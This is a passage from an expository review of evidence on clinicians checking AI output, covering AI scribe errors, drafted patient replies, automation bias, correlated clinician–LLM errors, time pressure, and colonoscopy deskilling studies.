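The number of errors found depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes, using two AI models to test each suspected error and clinicians to judge samples of the results. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing models raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Comparisons between products, or between one year's scribes and the next, therefore mean little unless the same reviewers applied the same rules. The audit found omissions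 in 15.4% of notes, close to the Davis physicians' figure.

Notes written by people contain errors too, so AI drafts add fewer errors than they contain. AI notes can be better or worse than human ones. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a study in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standardized primary care cases. The AI notes scored lower, especially on thoroughness, organization and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

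At Stony Brook University, however, physicians preferred an LLM's discharge summary to a human-written one for 95% of 60 hospital stays, according to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*. They found errors in both but fewer omissions in the LLM's, and no significant difference in likely harm. The patients had stayed for one to three weeks, and a person summarizing a record that long has more chances to leave something out than someone writing a note about a single consultation they attended.

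### What clinicians change, and why

In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. The physician who averaged 1.9% may have had better drafts or may not have minded the scribe's style, so the low figure is not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

Many edits correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* compared drafts with final text for 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and descriptions of diagnoses (25.9%). They changed terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) much less often.

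Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, why they edited AI-drafted notes. The clinicians described errors that only someone who had been in the room would recognize. One AI scribe recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another picked up a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy when a nurse came in. Clinicians also restored uncertainty, because a scribe might turn "possibly this" into a firm diagnosis, and added negative findings that drafts often left out, such as a symptom the patient had denied having.

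But 17 of the 30 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. Some edits serve several of these purposes. When the cause is uncertain, "likely due to diabetes" is more accurate than "due to diabetes", and it also protects the doctor if diabetes turns out not to be the cause. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how many errors a clinician caught. Measuring that requires comparing the final text with both the draft and an independent record of the visit.

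Knowing where errors tend to occur could help clinicians decide where to look. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient, and omissions were most common in the history and physical examination. The study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old, and newer models may make errors in other places.

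### Drafted replies in everyday use

Clinicians usually ignore AI-drafted replies when using them is optional. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed EHR logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system. Their overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, rising from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its prompts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three other trials with real messages in which use was 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In one of these, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

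These figures suggest under-reliance but can't confirm it, because the logs don't record whether the unused drafts were any good. Ignoring a good draft does less harm than ignoring a correct drug alert, because the clinician writes the reply instead. In New York, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so some drafts had no use. Message turnaround was 6.76% faster with the drafts, although staff took slightly more steps.

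A team at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing a draft would need. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used an LLM to match the content of AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. P is the share of the draft that also appears in the clinician's reply, and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Their score combines the two:

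F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best commercial model in the study. To turn its draft into their own reply, a clinician would have had to delete four fifths of the draft (P = 0.20) and write more than half of the reply themselves (R = 0.43). The team interprets its best models' scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

This probably overstates how much clinicians would edit. The measure is based on turning every draft into exactly the reply they would have written, but they might send a different, acceptable one. A colleague's reply, used as a draft, would have saved only 24%, so much of the mismatch reflects differences between clinicians. The score also gives deleting and adding text equal weight, though deleting is usually quicker.

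Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), goes further and suggests that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own, but the researchers did not time anyone, and the hospital did not use the models for live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the release that drafts won't help substantially until physicians edit less than 30% of the text.

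The drafts' omissions are more worrying for patients. Without special prompting or training, the small open models in the study included questions about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. In the release's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI replied that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. A physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The AI's reply contains nothing false for a reviewer to strike out, so the reviewer has to think of the missing question.

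### When checking cancels the time saved

An AI draft saves time only if the clinician can read it, edit it and check its claims in less time than it would take to write the document unaided. Careful checking can therefore cancel the saving.

In the hypothetical example below, W is 8 minutes and E is 3. The note makes 37 claims, about the average for the AI-generated notes described earlier. Confirming a claim from memory takes 2 seconds and looking it up in the record takes 20.

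| How the clinician checks the 37 claims | Checking time (C) | Total with draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and edits only | 0 min | 3.0 min | 5.0 min |
| All from memory | 1.2 min | 4.2 min | 3.8 min |
| 12 in the record, 25 from memory | 4.8 min | 7.8 min | 0.2 min |
| All in the record | 12.3 min | 15.3 min | −7.3 min |

The draft stops saving time once the clinician has to look up 13 claims, about a third of the note. A doctor who reviews the draft right after the visit may need to look up only a few, but one who leaves the day's notes until the evening will remember less and have to look up more claims or leave more unchecked. These times don't include searching for omissions, which could mean going through the transcript.

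W already includes the time a doctor spends looking things up when writing a note unaided. The draft adds the work of checking claims the doctor would never have made, and the AI-generated notes contained almost twice as many claims as the clinicians' own. A shorter draft would therefore take less time to check, as long as it left out nothing important.

If one draft in 19 contains a potentially serious error, as in the Davis pilot, a doctor who takes 4.8 minutes to check each note will spend about an hour and a half for each such error caught, even if the doctor misses none. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of these errors would have hurt someone, but the physicians in the pilot rated only the potential for harm.

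Measured time savings from AI drafts vary widely. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial with 17 physicians in Kyoto, those who edited LLM drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. They took longer on referrals. In Hu's review, one trial of drafted replies to patients found that physicians spent more time reading and no less time replying. Another found no change in either, although clinicians reported less exhaustion. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a drop in the median time for rehabilitation discharge summaries from 23 to 10 minutes, but 9 of the 11 summaries that researchers sampled for safety contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

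Editing AI drafts also more than halved the time emergency physicians in South Korea spent on discharge notes, from a median of 69.5 seconds to 32.0, Song, Park and colleagues report in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. The six physicians had written their own notes on the same cases about an hour earlier, so they could check much of the content from memory. Even so, their editing did not improve completeness, which raters scored at 4.34 out of 5 for the unedited drafts and 4.23 for the edited versions, according to JUCM. The lower score means that the physicians had removed some information the raters thought belonged there.

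## Why do trained clinicians miss errors they could have caught?

A clinician can catch a tool's error only if some available information contradicts it, as the drug reference contradicts a false alert. Sometimes no such information is available. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of software that classifies cells in bone marrow samples. The diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on the percentage of plasma cells, and experienced hematologists disagree about which borderline cells to count, so looking longer at such a cell won't show whether the software was wrong. The software may also calculate a 52% probability that it is a plasma cell but display only "plasma cell", so the doctor doesn't learn how uncertain the classification was.

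Other errors are visible in principle but beyond a particular clinician's knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore separates two conditions for oversight, that errors can be detected and that the person checking is able to detect them. The best evidence that both conditions hold is that clinicians get the same case right without the tool. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists made 920 reviews with an AI tool, including 312 of slides with carcinoma, and missed the diagnosis 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 reviews. These 19 came from six cases, which had features such as damaged tissue or a normal surface above an invasive cancer. Pathologists found the carcinoma in four of the six cases when they worked without the AI, so they could have caught at least some of the shared errors.

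### Origins in aviation research

Psychologists studied this kind of error in simulated cockpits before it became a medical concern. Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

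Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. They also underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Blind faith in the aid is therefore a poor explanation for their mistakes, because they knew it was fallible and still relied on it for much of the monitoring.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that attention is central to both automation bias and complacency (insufficient monitoring of automation). It found both in experts as well as novices. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) applied the idea to health care in a systematic review of 74 studies from several fields. In most of the research, performance was better overall with decision support, as in Skitka's experiment.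 Over-reliance varied with people's experience, trust and confidence, and with workload, task complexity and time pressure.

According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, Goddard's review found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. Hedman's eardrum study reported a higher figure, 54%, but it counts only cases where participants answered correctly and then received wrong advice. These switches to the wrong advice made up about 3% of all the answers participants gave with the tool.

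### Attention moves away from a reliable tool's work

If attention is the problem, people should consult less independent information when they have a tool, and they should do worst when it fails to raise a warning. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) tests this directly, using logs of every use of the drug reference in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. Among students who opened the reference, reading it took up 34% of their time without alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, fewer students looked that medicine up than when they had no software. Those who didn't look it up missed the danger more often. Students chose what to look up, so differences in how careful or knowledgeable they were may account for some of that gap.

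Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when several tasks compete for attention, but doctors can also over-rely on a tool when they have only one task. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six in health care, and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically diagnoses that were complicated to verify. In the prescribing experiment, students who missed dangerous medicines experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. This fits better with students handing part of the job to the tool than with their being overwhelmed.

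Mammography provides a longer record of what happens when a tool fails to mark something. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) programs place marks, called prompts, on areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers. They chose the cases so that the program had failed to prompt 20 of the cancers. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, which surprised the researchers. The program might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been hard to see.

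The team showed the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who recalled significantly more of the cancers. The gap was widest for cancers that the program had missed. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so differences between the readers could explain part of the gap.

A larger data set avoids this problem. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had each read the same 180 mammograms with and without prompts, and the trial had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked behind that average. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided, and a reader's discriminating ability as

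sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where specificity is the share of healthy women the reader correctly did not recall. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. They then estimated how prompts changed the probability that a given reader would recall a given cancer.

For the 44 less discriminating readers, prompts raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings. For the six most discriminating readers, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 26), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data, so the loss among the six readers needs confirmation. That loss also conflicts with the usual finding that experts resist wrong advice better.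 But the best readers had more detections to lose on hard cancers, since weaker readers would have missed many of them anyway.

By contrast, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* concludes that missing prompts did not mislead readers, who recalled 29 cancers that the program had not prompted. These recalls show that readers kept looking for themselves, but showing that they looked as well as they would have without the program requires a comparison with unaided reading.

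### Checking costs more than it usually yields

Checking a tool's output helps a clinician only when the tool is wrong. If the tool errs once in 20 outputs, 19 of every 20 checks only confirm the output, and each takes as long as the one that finds the error. It is therefore reasonable to check somewhat less, especially where an error would do little harm. If this explanation is right, people will check less thoroughly as checking takes more work.

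The prescribing logs partly support this. Students typically spent 2 minutes 45 seconds on a patient with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a patient with eight, while the share of that time spent on the drug reference fell from 34% to 20%. That works out to roughly 18 seconds of reading per medicine for the simpler patients and 8 for the more complex ones. Students were about as likely to open the relevant reference in both cases, but they seem to have read less about each medicine, and reading less was associated with more errors.

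Easier access to the right information would not prevent all of these errors. Among students who opened the reference for a medicine with a false alert, 46% still withheld the medicine, even though the reference contradicted the alert. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without taking it in. Skitka suggests that people may instead notice the contrary information but give it less weight than the computer's.

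PSQH describes a hospital error that fits Skitka's suggestion. A pharmacy employee accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the ordering system when the doctor had wanted Dilantin, a seizure drug. A nurse later noticed that the display on the medicine cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record. Finding the discrepancy was the hard part of checking, but the nurse then trusted the display.

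### The first answer shapes the next one

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a first impression. If people anchor on a wrong suggestion, their answers will shift toward it even when they reject it. In the pathology study, one pathologist rejected the AI's reading of low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal cells) and chose high-grade dysplasia, but the patient had invasive cancer. Anchoring could explain this mistake, but so could the difficulty of the slide.

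Anchoring on the tool's answer is a less convincing explanation of the mammography results. Alberdi's readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the prompts, which only mark areas to inspect. Hedman's participants had also answered unaided first, though they may have forgotten their answers. The timing of the advice probably matters, but these studies didn't vary it.

An early label can also affect which evidence a doctor goes on to collect. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from patients' outcomes that an AI's classification was wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels made no difference to recovery.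 Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
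| Correct effectiveness rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Share treated, "high" and "low" sensitivity | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Average rating, "high" and "low" sensitivity | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often, so they saw more of them recover after treatment. In the second experiment, the average physician would have seen about 16 such recoveries in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group. The AI's label would have seemed correct to anyone who remembered the recoveries instead of comparing recovery rates. Physicians who gave more doses in that experiment also tended to rate the useless drug as more effective.

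Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was new to everyone, nobody told the physicians that the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. These reasons justify the physicians' treatment decisions better than their ratings of the drug. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from. But in the second, the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and treated 11. Around 70% of each group recovered, which was enough to suggest that the drug did little, but physicians still rated it 47.

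Only the first experiment measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability, and neither predicted how much they relied on the labels. An earlier version, run with members of the public and with instructions that did not stress AI, produced much the same results. The experiments therefore show how a wrong label can mislead physicians, but they do not show that a label from an AI misleads them more than one from a colleague or guideline would.

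### Does confident wording hide errors?

LLMs usually write in the same confident style whether they are right or wrong. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals raised concerns about confident but wrong answers. A consultant surgeon pointed out that the uncertainty in a junior doctor's voice often reveals a mistake, and that cue may be missing from an AI's answer.

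Fluent, assured wording could plausibly make clinicians over-rely on AI advice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. A test would have to present the same wrong advice in both assured and hesitant wording. Over-reliance doesn't require fluent prose, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions that consisted of only a category on a scale.

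Clinicians may miss errors more because the content is plausible than because of its tone. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably follow treatment and should return in three months. Hesitant wording might prompt a second look, but because six months is a normal interval, the doctor would still need to consider this patient's history to notice the error.

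### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling images missed more of the targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one version, where 10% of the images contained targets, they missed more than half of them. This pattern suggests a change in response bias, with people becoming more inclined to answer "nothing there".

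Combining several people's judgments reduced errors in most conditions but did not prevent these misses. If each person independently misses a target 55% of the time, a majority of seven will miss it about 61% of the time. Adding reviewers makes the result worse when each is more likely to miss the target than to catch it.

A better tool makes fewer errors, and rarer errors may be harder for a clinician to catch. The better tool may still be safer. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the clinician missed 20 of 50 errors. If the error rate fell to 1% and the detection rate halved to 30%, the clinician would miss 7 of the 10 errors, and even missing all 10 would be an improvement. The research on rare targets is a reason to doubt that human checking adds much to a very accurate tool, but it is not a reason to prefer a less accurate one. That research also studied people labeling images,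 and clinicians checking AI advice may behave differently.

### When the clinician and the tool make the same mistakes

Even a fully attentive clinician is a poor check on a tool if both fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 cases. Working separately, a clinician is wrong in 95 and an LLM in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). In the example, both are wrong in 15, about twice as many. The table also includes the extreme in which the clinician would have been wrong in every case the LLM got wrong.

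| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Only the LLM wrong | Share of LLM errors the clinician could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7 | 68 | About 90% |
| With some overlap | 15 | 60 | 80% |
| With complete overlap | 75 | 0 | 0% |

The clinician's accuracy is the same in every row, and so is the LLM's. The last column is a rough ceiling on the detection rate, because it counts an error as catchable only if the clinician would have got the case right alone. Clinicians may sometimes do better, since noticing that the LLM gave a different answer could make them reconsider even when their own was also wrong. They will do worse whenever they give up a correct answer for the LLM's wrong one, which moves a case from "only the LLM wrong" to "both wrong".

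Clinicians and AI may make some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment from the 1980s in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than chance would predict. Versions tend to fail together when some inputs are harder for all of them. Povyakalo and colleagues report that in mammography, the CAD program's errors also correlated positively with the readers'. LLMs may also pick up doctors' habits of thought from the medical text they are trained on.

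Doctors and LLMs fail in somewhat different ways. Doctors get tired, for example, and an LLM's answer can change when the same clinical information is reordered. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which the LLMs' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. A doctor may therefore be a better check on an LLM than a second LLM, as long as the doctor's judgment stays independent.

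An LLM's answer can also depend on the clinician's. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, an LLM gave all of the clinician's proposed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. These figures come from a later analysis of only 58 cases, but the gap is large. A doctor who takes such agreement as a second opinion may only be seeing their own opinion repeated. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count, from a hospital's own cases, of how often clinicians and LLMs make the same errors, so the overlap in a working hospital is still unknown.

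## Do heavy workloads and long reliance on AI weaken checking?

There is little direct evidence on whether overworked clinicians miss more AI errors. Researchers have done more work on whether clinicians lose skills by using AI, but the results conflict, and most come from colonoscopy.

### Time pressure in pathology

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye because some genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumor cells. The participants judged all the images first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown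 for half of the images. The AI was a real program that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an answer as automation bias if the participant had been right without the AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing. Automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), and was just as common with the countdown as without it. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of AI errors that participants missed.

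To measure severity, the researchers looked at how far the final estimates in those 38 cases were from the true percentage. They also calculated how far participants had moved toward the AI:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the participant's initial estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. Someone who starts at 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 35% scores 15/(5 + 15) = 0.75. Ignoring the AI gives 0 and adopting its estimate gives 1.

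| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average reliance, all images | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Right answers changed to wrong after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance in those 19 cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |

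The errors were 8.4 points larger under time pressure, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a standard error of roughly 6, this could easily be chance. The researchers didn't test the difference for significance. The rise in reliance across all images, from 0.49 to 0.55, is better supported (P < 0.01).

Relying more on the AI under time pressure can make sense, because the countdown made participants' own estimates less accurate but didn't affect the AI's. The countdown increased the average error by 0.5 points with AI and 1.7 points without AI, although that difference could be due to chance. The AI was less helpful for deciding whether a sample passed the 25% threshold. Participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38.

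In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same experiment further. They treated each final estimate as a weighted average of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the participant's own, and the countdown increased its weight. They interpret this as anchoring but note that giving independent advice about 50% weight is generally rational. Participants who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. Because the data come from the same 28 people, the second paper does not replicate the first.

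A countdown is also a poor substitute for a heavy workload. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a time limit on each one. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting research on other tasks. In one study, people relied on automation more under time pressure, and in another they relied on it less.

### Reading volume, interruptions and fatigue

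Hardly any research tests overload and AI errors together. Rosbach's experiment is an exception, but judging 20 images is very different from working a long shift. We have to estimate how a full day's work affects checking mostly from research on radiologists' errors in general.

*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a dramatic rise in radiologists' workload over the past two decades. Radiologists also face more urgent scans, such as those for stroke and trauma, which interrupt their other reading. The review cites several studies that support limiting workload to reduce errors, but it doesn't estimate how much the error rate rises with each additional scan or hour. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

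The kinds of errors radiologists make suggest that fatigue would matter most in spotting findings. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) reproduces figures from a widely used classification of radiology errors. In 42% of cases, radiologists failed to see a finding that was visible in retrospect. Another 22% were due to "satisfaction of search", in which a reader finds one abnormality and misses another. Faulty reasoning accounted for only 9%. The paper attributes some missed findings to lapses in attention, and lists tiredness and stress among the reasons a radiologist's performance varies over time.

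If tired radiologists mainly fail to see things, fatigue should be most dangerous when the AI has also missed something, because they then have to find it unprompted. A correct AI mark could also cause satisfaction of search, where the reader confirms the marked finding and stops looking for others. Both predictions are plausible but need testing with tired readers and known AI errors.

Overload can't fully explain missed errors. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, students who missed dangerous medicines had a lower mental load than those who caught them. In a study of EHR alerts by Ancker and colleagues, how much work clinicians had did not predict whether they accepted alerts. Lighter workloads may therefore help less than one would expect.

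Busy clinicians also have a practical reason to agree with a tool, since agreeing is quicker and requires no explanation. According to Parikh and Lexa, some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with an AI's false alarm, which slows them down.

### Does AI leave more time for checking?

In principle, AI could solve the problem by reducing the workload. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44% in the MASAI breast-screening trial, while sensitivity improved. A hospital could use that saving to give radiologists more time for difficult mammograms, or it could have them screen about 1.8 times as many women (1/0.56), which would leave them as busy as before.

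Time savings of this size are not typical. Parikh and Lexa describe a systematic review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time reported a reduction, but three meta-analyses, covering a total of 12 studies, found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest. Checking the AI's output can also use up the time it saves, as it can with AI-written notes.

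Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, warn that employers may use any time saved to raise productivity targets. They also worry that radiologists will be left with only difficult cases and constant verification, without the easier work that lets them recover. Their opinion article gives no figures on how hospitals have used the time saved. The concern is reasonable, but it is unclear how often this happens.

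Reading more scans makes each patient less safe only if radiologists catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as volume rises. If they still catch 60%, for example, the total number of missed errors rises but the risk per scan stays the same. Testing whether the detection rate falls would require a trial that varies the number of scans as well as the AI's accuracy.

Evidence on burnout is similarly inconclusive. Parikh and Lexa compare two surveys from China. In one, of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among AI users (40.9%) than non-users (38.6%). It was also more common with heavier use, and the risk was higher still for AI users who had a high workload or low acceptance of AI. In the other, which covered radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout.

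Each survey collected answers only once, so neither can show that AI caused the difference. Overstretched hospitals may be quicker to buy AI, which would make it look harmful, and radiologists who burn out may leave, which would make long-term use look protective. Parikh and Lexa also cite a meta-analysis that linked physician burnout to twice as many patient safety incidents. AI may therefore affect errors through burnout, but these surveys can't show whether it raises or lowers them.

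### The Polish colonoscopy study

Even a clinician with plenty of time needs the skill to notice what a tool has missed. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen during the examination.

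*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial, so the software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

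Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, and the endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Any extra misses may have been mostly less advanced growths, but the study was too small to rule out an effect on the more dangerous ones.

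Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study. The centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests this heavier workload could have caused the drop.

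That explanation is possible but weaker than it looks from the numbers. The count leaves out screening colonoscopies, which had stopped, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less than the count did. The study also has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for caution. Their detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the endoscopists had earlier achieved without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients or in working conditions could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain the pattern if AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

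Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell most at the centers where it had been highest, including by 12.1 points at one that started at 39.7%. Among five of the endoscopists, all women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The smaller drop among the other 14, from 25.2% to 22.4%, could be due to chance.

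Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), calls this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably finds polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter argues that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

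Replying to the letter and two others, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said their study was hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. If it is, it also complicates the evidence in favor of AI, because randomized trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI, often by the same endoscopists. In Poland, such a comparison in the second period would have shown a benefit of 2.9 points (25.3% against 22.4%), even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than unaided detection in the first period.

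### Results from Norway and Japan

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

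Among the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly. Six endoscopists did worse after AI than before, five did better and two did about the same.

These results don't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

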